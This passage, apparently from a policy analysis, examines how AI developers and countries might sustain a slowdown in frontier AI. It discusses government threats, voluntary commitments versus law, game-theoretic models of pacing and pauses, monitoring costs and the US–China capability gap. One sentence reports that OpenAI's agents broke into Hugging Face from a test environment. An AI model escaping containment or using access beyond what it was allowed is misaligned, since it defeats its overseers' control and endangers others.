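Third, a government can make a threat. In the first payoff table, a developer gains 2 by breaking a shared promise. Suppose the government threatens to respond to a breach with a law that lowers every developer's payoff by 8. A developer then expects to lose by cheating if it thinks the chance of such a law is greater than one in four. Since the law would also hurt companies that had kept their word, developers would have a reason to watch each other.

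The threat works only if the law would be worse for the developers than the promise. A law that only required both developers to restrain themselves would leave them as well off as a promise that both kept, and better off than a race, so they should ask for it. This may be one reason Amodei and Altman want federal rules.

### When the government wants speed

Trump's stated aim is to win the race to superintelligence. When he signed the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused such cooperation, despite making progress with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in September.

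A president who thinks this way can still ask for audits, but he cannot credibly threaten to slow everyone down if the audits go badly. If companies believe he will never support such a law, the chance in the example above drops to zero and the threat deters no one. Companies also have nobody to set a common limit for them, and setting one themselves would expose them to the antitrust claims described in the previous section. They might even fear losing the government's goodwill if they slowed down.

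An order that Trump signed in June 2026 shows how far his administration will go to oversee frontier AI. It provides for government review of some models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The final version allows 30 days. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

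A review period that applied equally to every developer could act as a short shared delay, because no company would fall behind competitors by waiting. It would delay only releases, so companies could still train stronger models and use them in their own research, where Amodei sees much of the danger.

### A British proposal for the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek an international compact on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

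Burnham hopes leaders will agree on the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. He also expects the institute to propose international technical standards, which could give countries a common way to test models. So far he has not proposed a pause or a limit on capabilities.

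According to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, the United States and China would both have to agree to the compact, and few people know what form it would take. One official compared the plan to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could start without those two countries, but most frontier developers would then be free to carry on. The G20's most recent text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2 September 2026), instead promotes AI as a source of productivity and economic growth.

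### Law or promises

Many supporters of the early promises saw them as a stopgap. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the 2023 commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

A law would also bind companies that did not sign the 2026 accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Lawmakers could set one threshold for every company and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

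One advantage of promises is speed. The first seven companies undertook their commitments immediately in 2023, while a law might have taken years. Promises are also easier to update. The July 2023 text used GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of the frontier, and the White House had to revise its wording within two months, which would have been much harder for Congress to do with a law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods under a voluntary scheme and follow the same scheme in several countries. The Seoul commitments covered Chinese, European and American companies in a single text, which no national legislature could have done.

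Government rules do not always last longer than companies' promises. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies had made to Biden's White House. The review period in the 2026 order also shrank by two thirds before Trump signed it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an order, but companies could lobby to weaken it, as they did with the draft order.

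These are good arguments for using promises to work out what companies should test, report and audit, but much weaker ones for relying on a promise to stop. Wang and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on how well either voluntary or mandatory AI rules work. But companies often left no public evidence that they had kept even easy promises. Lawmakers could make the Seoul promise binding by having someone other than the companies decide where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it.

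## How long a slowdown between AI developers could last

Two economic models from autumn 2026 deal with how long AI rivals could hold back. In one, two companies that care only about profit can keep to a safe pace indefinitely if the risk of disaster is high enough. In the other, two countries agree to a pause, but growing computing power leaves them less and less time to respond to cheating. Neither model includes a third player, but in practice an agreement could last only as long as developers outside it stayed behind or slowed down too.

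### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies would pace AI development without government intervention, a question prompted by Amodei's September essay. In an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), developers made a single, final choice about how much safety to give up for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other.

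Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, measured in years of full-speed progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that carries no risk, given the current state of safety research. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. *D* is the amount by which the more capable firm's capability exceeds this threshold. When *D* is positive, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a rate λ(*D*), which may rise with *D*.

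Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Firm 1's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

The state of the game is the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. A firm using a Markov strategy chooses its speed from the current state alone, so it cannot punish a rival for something the rival did last year. Two such strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy, whatever state the game starts from.

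#### Tied firms

An example adapted from one by Fudenberg and Koh uses α = 0.2, β = 0.1, *r* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. Disaster occurs at a constant rate of 9 percent a year anywhere above the threshold.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and at the threshold. If both advance at half speed, they stay there, and each firm's profit grows by 5 percent a year without risk. That is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profit. If both race, profit grows by 10 percent a year, but the race may end in disaster. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45 years of current profit, so both firms prefer pacing.

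If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for it to catch up, which takes *D*/*g* years. Their profits stand still in the meantime, and the models they have already built remain dangerous. With a wait of *w* years, pausing is worth

(1 − e^(−0.39*w*))/0.39 + 4e^(−0.39*w*).

The first part is the profit earned during the wait, and the second is the value of pacing safely afterwards, reduced to account for the delay and the chance of disaster before safe pacing begins.

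| Months of full-speed progress above the threshold | Months of waiting | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 18 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| 12 | 24 | 3.22 | 3.45 |

The two values are equal at about 7.5 months above the threshold. Two firms that start six months above it both stop. They face an 8.6 percent chance of disaster during the year of waiting, and if they avoid it, they continue at half speed along the threshold. Two firms that start 12 months above it both race. A year later they are 18 months above it, and a pause is even less attractive. Racing ends in disaster after about 11 years on average, but firms that discount the future at 30 percent a year care little about profits that far away.

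In this model, the firms that have gone furthest beyond what is safe are the least willing to stop, so if a slowdown is delayed too long, it never happens.

#### How much risk it takes

If both firms slow down from full speed to the threshold's speed, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5 percent a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 10 percent, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two amounts are the cutoffs.

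When the risk is below 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both firms would earn more by racing, so neither wants a restraint clause. Between 5 and 10 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in the second payoff table at the start. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down temporarily even if its rival kept racing.

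When the risk rises with *D*, the same rule applies to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant risk at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the rising risk.

Strategies that punish past conduct don't move the lower line. If both firms threaten to race forever after any breach, they can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it leaves them at least as well off as racing. They need no extra patience, unlike in the repeated game between two developers, because the rival responds at once.

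If two firms are so patient that α exceeds the discount rate plus the disaster risk, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so the most profitable arrangement is not always the safest.

#### When one firm leads

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and a year ahead of its rival, which is racing to catch up. If the leader advances at half speed, the rival catches up in two years. During that time the leader's profit stays constant, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's progress takes away.

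If both firms keep to the threshold once the follower has caught up, slowing down is worth 3.70 to the leader. If the follower keeps racing, slowing down is worth 3.40. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. The follower would not help its case by slowing down early, because the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up.

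A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With these numbers, a leader at the threshold would rather race than wait once it is more than about 2.9 years ahead, because it would have to spend almost six years giving up its lead before joint pacing began.

#### What the result depends on

In this race, a firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can respond. If a lead let one firm shut out its rival permanently, the threat to race in response would no longer deter either firm from racing, as happened in the repeated game with a permanent prize.

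The model's firms also know exactly where the threshold is, and it rises at the same speed whatever they do. Real developers would have to estimate it, and a firm that doubted the risk would see no reason to pause. In the model, faster safety research helps because it lets firms advance quickly without danger. If *g* were 0.8, the dividing lines would drop to 2 and 4 percent, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 9 percent.

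By contrast, the assumption that firms care only about profit makes restraint harder to support. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms counted the harm to others as well as the loss of their own business. In the example, both firms would race at a risk of 4 percent a year, even though that means about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

### Models that rivals cannot see

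Developers often keep their strongest models to themselves for months. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore race for *L* years before its rival notices, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Both firms then race at the same top speed, so the rival never catches up.

With the example's numbers and a disaster risk of λ, secretly racing is worth

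1/(0.15 + λ) − [1/(0.15 + λ) − 1/(0.20 + λ)]e^(−(0.15 + λ)*L*),

compared with 4 for pacing. Setting the two equal gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

| Risk of disaster a year (percent) | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 5.5 | 5 months |
| 6 | 11 months |
| 7 | 24 months |
| 8 | 42 months |
| 10 or more | Any length |

Secrecy does the most damage when the risk is barely high enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could track models before release, which would shorten the lag before a rival learns of a developer's progress. The evaluators' findings would have to reach the rival within weeks.

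The extension wrongly treats unreleased models as harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a hidden model can endanger everyone while rival developers still believe the agreement is holding.

### A pause that weakens as computing power grows

Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms' top speed is constant. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan lets it rise, because countries that pause their AI research may keep installing chips.

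In the example, one country leads and another follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

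Both countries now agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it starts from the same capability with twice the research capacity and needs only 8.6 months. The follower's visible position has not changed over that year, but the leader now has over three months less to discover the programme and restart its own.

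#### How the example reaches month 18.9

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the technology. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing lowers it by 0.8. For example, when both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

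| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One secretly advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the cheat, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries need monitoring. If the other side discovers a secret programme in time, it restarts its own, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let *q* be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating does not pay when

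1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

so *q* must be at least 32 percent. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

If inspectors discover a programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a minimum response window of about 6.9 months.

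| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

By month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time has dropped to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost more than the agreement is worth. Even before then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because both countries racing is also an equilibrium.

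#### Making the pause last longer

Halving the cost of monitoring lets each country afford twice as much of it, so a response window of about 3.5 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts through month 31.8, when 4.2 months of the pause remain. The follower would need all of that time to catch up, so any later attempt would not finish before the planned restart, and Gan's game no longer applies. In this case, the agreement's end date limits cooperation, rather than a failure of deterrence.

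The countries can also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, and each country will pay slightly more for monitoring. The minimum window shrinks to 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. These countries can afford to verify the safety work if doing so adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

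Slow reactions shorten the possible slowdown almost as much as good monitoring extends it. The last workable date is month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, but month 10.9 if it needs two. The date also moves up to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

The window for a slowdown shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Countries could keep it from shrinking if they also stopped adding chips, but they would then go without those chips in hospitals, offices and everywhere else.

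#### How far to trust the dates

Gan derived these dates from assumptions rather than data. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the assumption that AI would go from automating programming to outperforming every human expert in 18 months. Gan chose the value of control, the monitoring cost and the risks in the game, and acknowledges that the national values are not based on evidence. Doubling the monitoring cost would rule out an agreement from the first day.

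The dates also change substantially if the game uses the scenario's own risks. A race from the start then has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If the danger of full-speed development is 25 percent instead of the scenario's 75, cooperation is worth so little that the countries will pay for monitoring only through month 0.1. The model is better evidence that restraint can weaken over time than that it would fail in any particular month.

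It is also unclear what the follower would gain by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. The follower gains from cheating only if it can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

#### From countries to companies

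The leading American developers resemble each other much more than Gan's two countries do. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one can start at half that cost.

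If the rivals are equally capable, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats. How long they can sustain a pause then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is six months of full-speed progress, they cannot sustain a pause at all. If it is nine months, they can sustain one until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4.

Growing computing power would also worsen the problem of hidden models. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a three-month lead. If more chips had doubled the firm's top speed, its lead would be nine months.

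Companies have some advantages over countries. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, and monitoring a company's computers does not require sending foreign inspectors into another country's most sensitive facilities. Companies can also sign contracts with penalties. In Gan's game, a player caught cheating loses only the benefits of cooperation. If it also faced a penalty of 1 in the game's payoff units, a 22 percent chance of timely discovery would be enough to deter it, instead of 32 percent, and the minimum window would drop from 6.9 months to 4.4.

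### Developers outside the agreement

A third developer could catch up with two that had paused, then overtake them. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, its capability would then determine *D*, and the paused firms would face the danger without the profits. This is why much of the debate about slowing down concerns China.

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. They can also wait a few months and buy training material for much less than the leaders paid, or use methods that American developers have already shown to work.

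The shorter estimate of the gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch uses public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models. ChinaTalk would add two months to account for this, for a total of about nine months.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the longer gap starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has increased with computing power in the past. Using the limited evidence from distillation experiments, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the institute estimated that copying lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk suspects that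 the full benefit of following close behind the leaders is somewhat larger.

#### Why slowing down need not lose the lead

If a 16-fold advantage in computing power accounts for 13 months of the American lead, each halving of American computing power shortens that lead by a little over three months. American developers could therefore use half as much computing power for research and still expect to be ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

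Delaying releases might reduce the American lead even less. If American companies tested each model for an extra six months before anyone outside could use it, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might stay about the same or even widen. But a release delay would not slow the development of the models that American companies use in their own research. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

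*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a smaller American advantage in computing power, nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could match its competitor's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. One objection he considers is that China could weaken this advantage by pooling its companies' chips in one project.

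#### The case that outsiders would catch up

The gap may be closing. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow AI development through excessive regulation. But the gap would also close if Chinese companies had become better at copying American models, and in that case they would slow down when the American companies did.

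Some of China's progress comes from its own work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. It estimates that China is three to six months behind American AI, and quotes an estimate that this gap could almost double without distillation. DeepSeek and others have found ways to train good models with fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this undermines its own estimate, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and usually find more improvements.

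Chinese companies may also choose to depend less on American models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

American companies are trying to end the copying too. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences work, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but an American pause will slow them less. In Gan's model the first effect is larger, and halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

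New export rules may widen the gap further. On 19 November, the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, but questions whether the department will enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. But the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, and others may find new places to rent them, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

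#### How far ahead is far enough

China is unlikely to join a slowdown soon. The state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, said in the episode that Beijing takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

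Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because Americans keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to overtake them. If so, better export controls will lengthen the lead without making anyone more willing to slow down.

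If two American developers made a pact, their closest competitor outside it would probably be another American company. Amodei considers the leading American companies only a few months apart, so a third could catch up well before any Chinese developer did. It might also have nearly as many chips as the two that had paused, so it would depend less on copying their work than a Chinese developer would.

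The parties could include an escape clause tied to the size of their lead, for example one that lets each resume training once a developer outside the agreement is no more than four months behind. They would have to choose how to measure the lead in advance, because estimates of China's lag alone range from three to about nine months. Under one measure they might be free to resume training on the day they signed, while under another they could pause for months.
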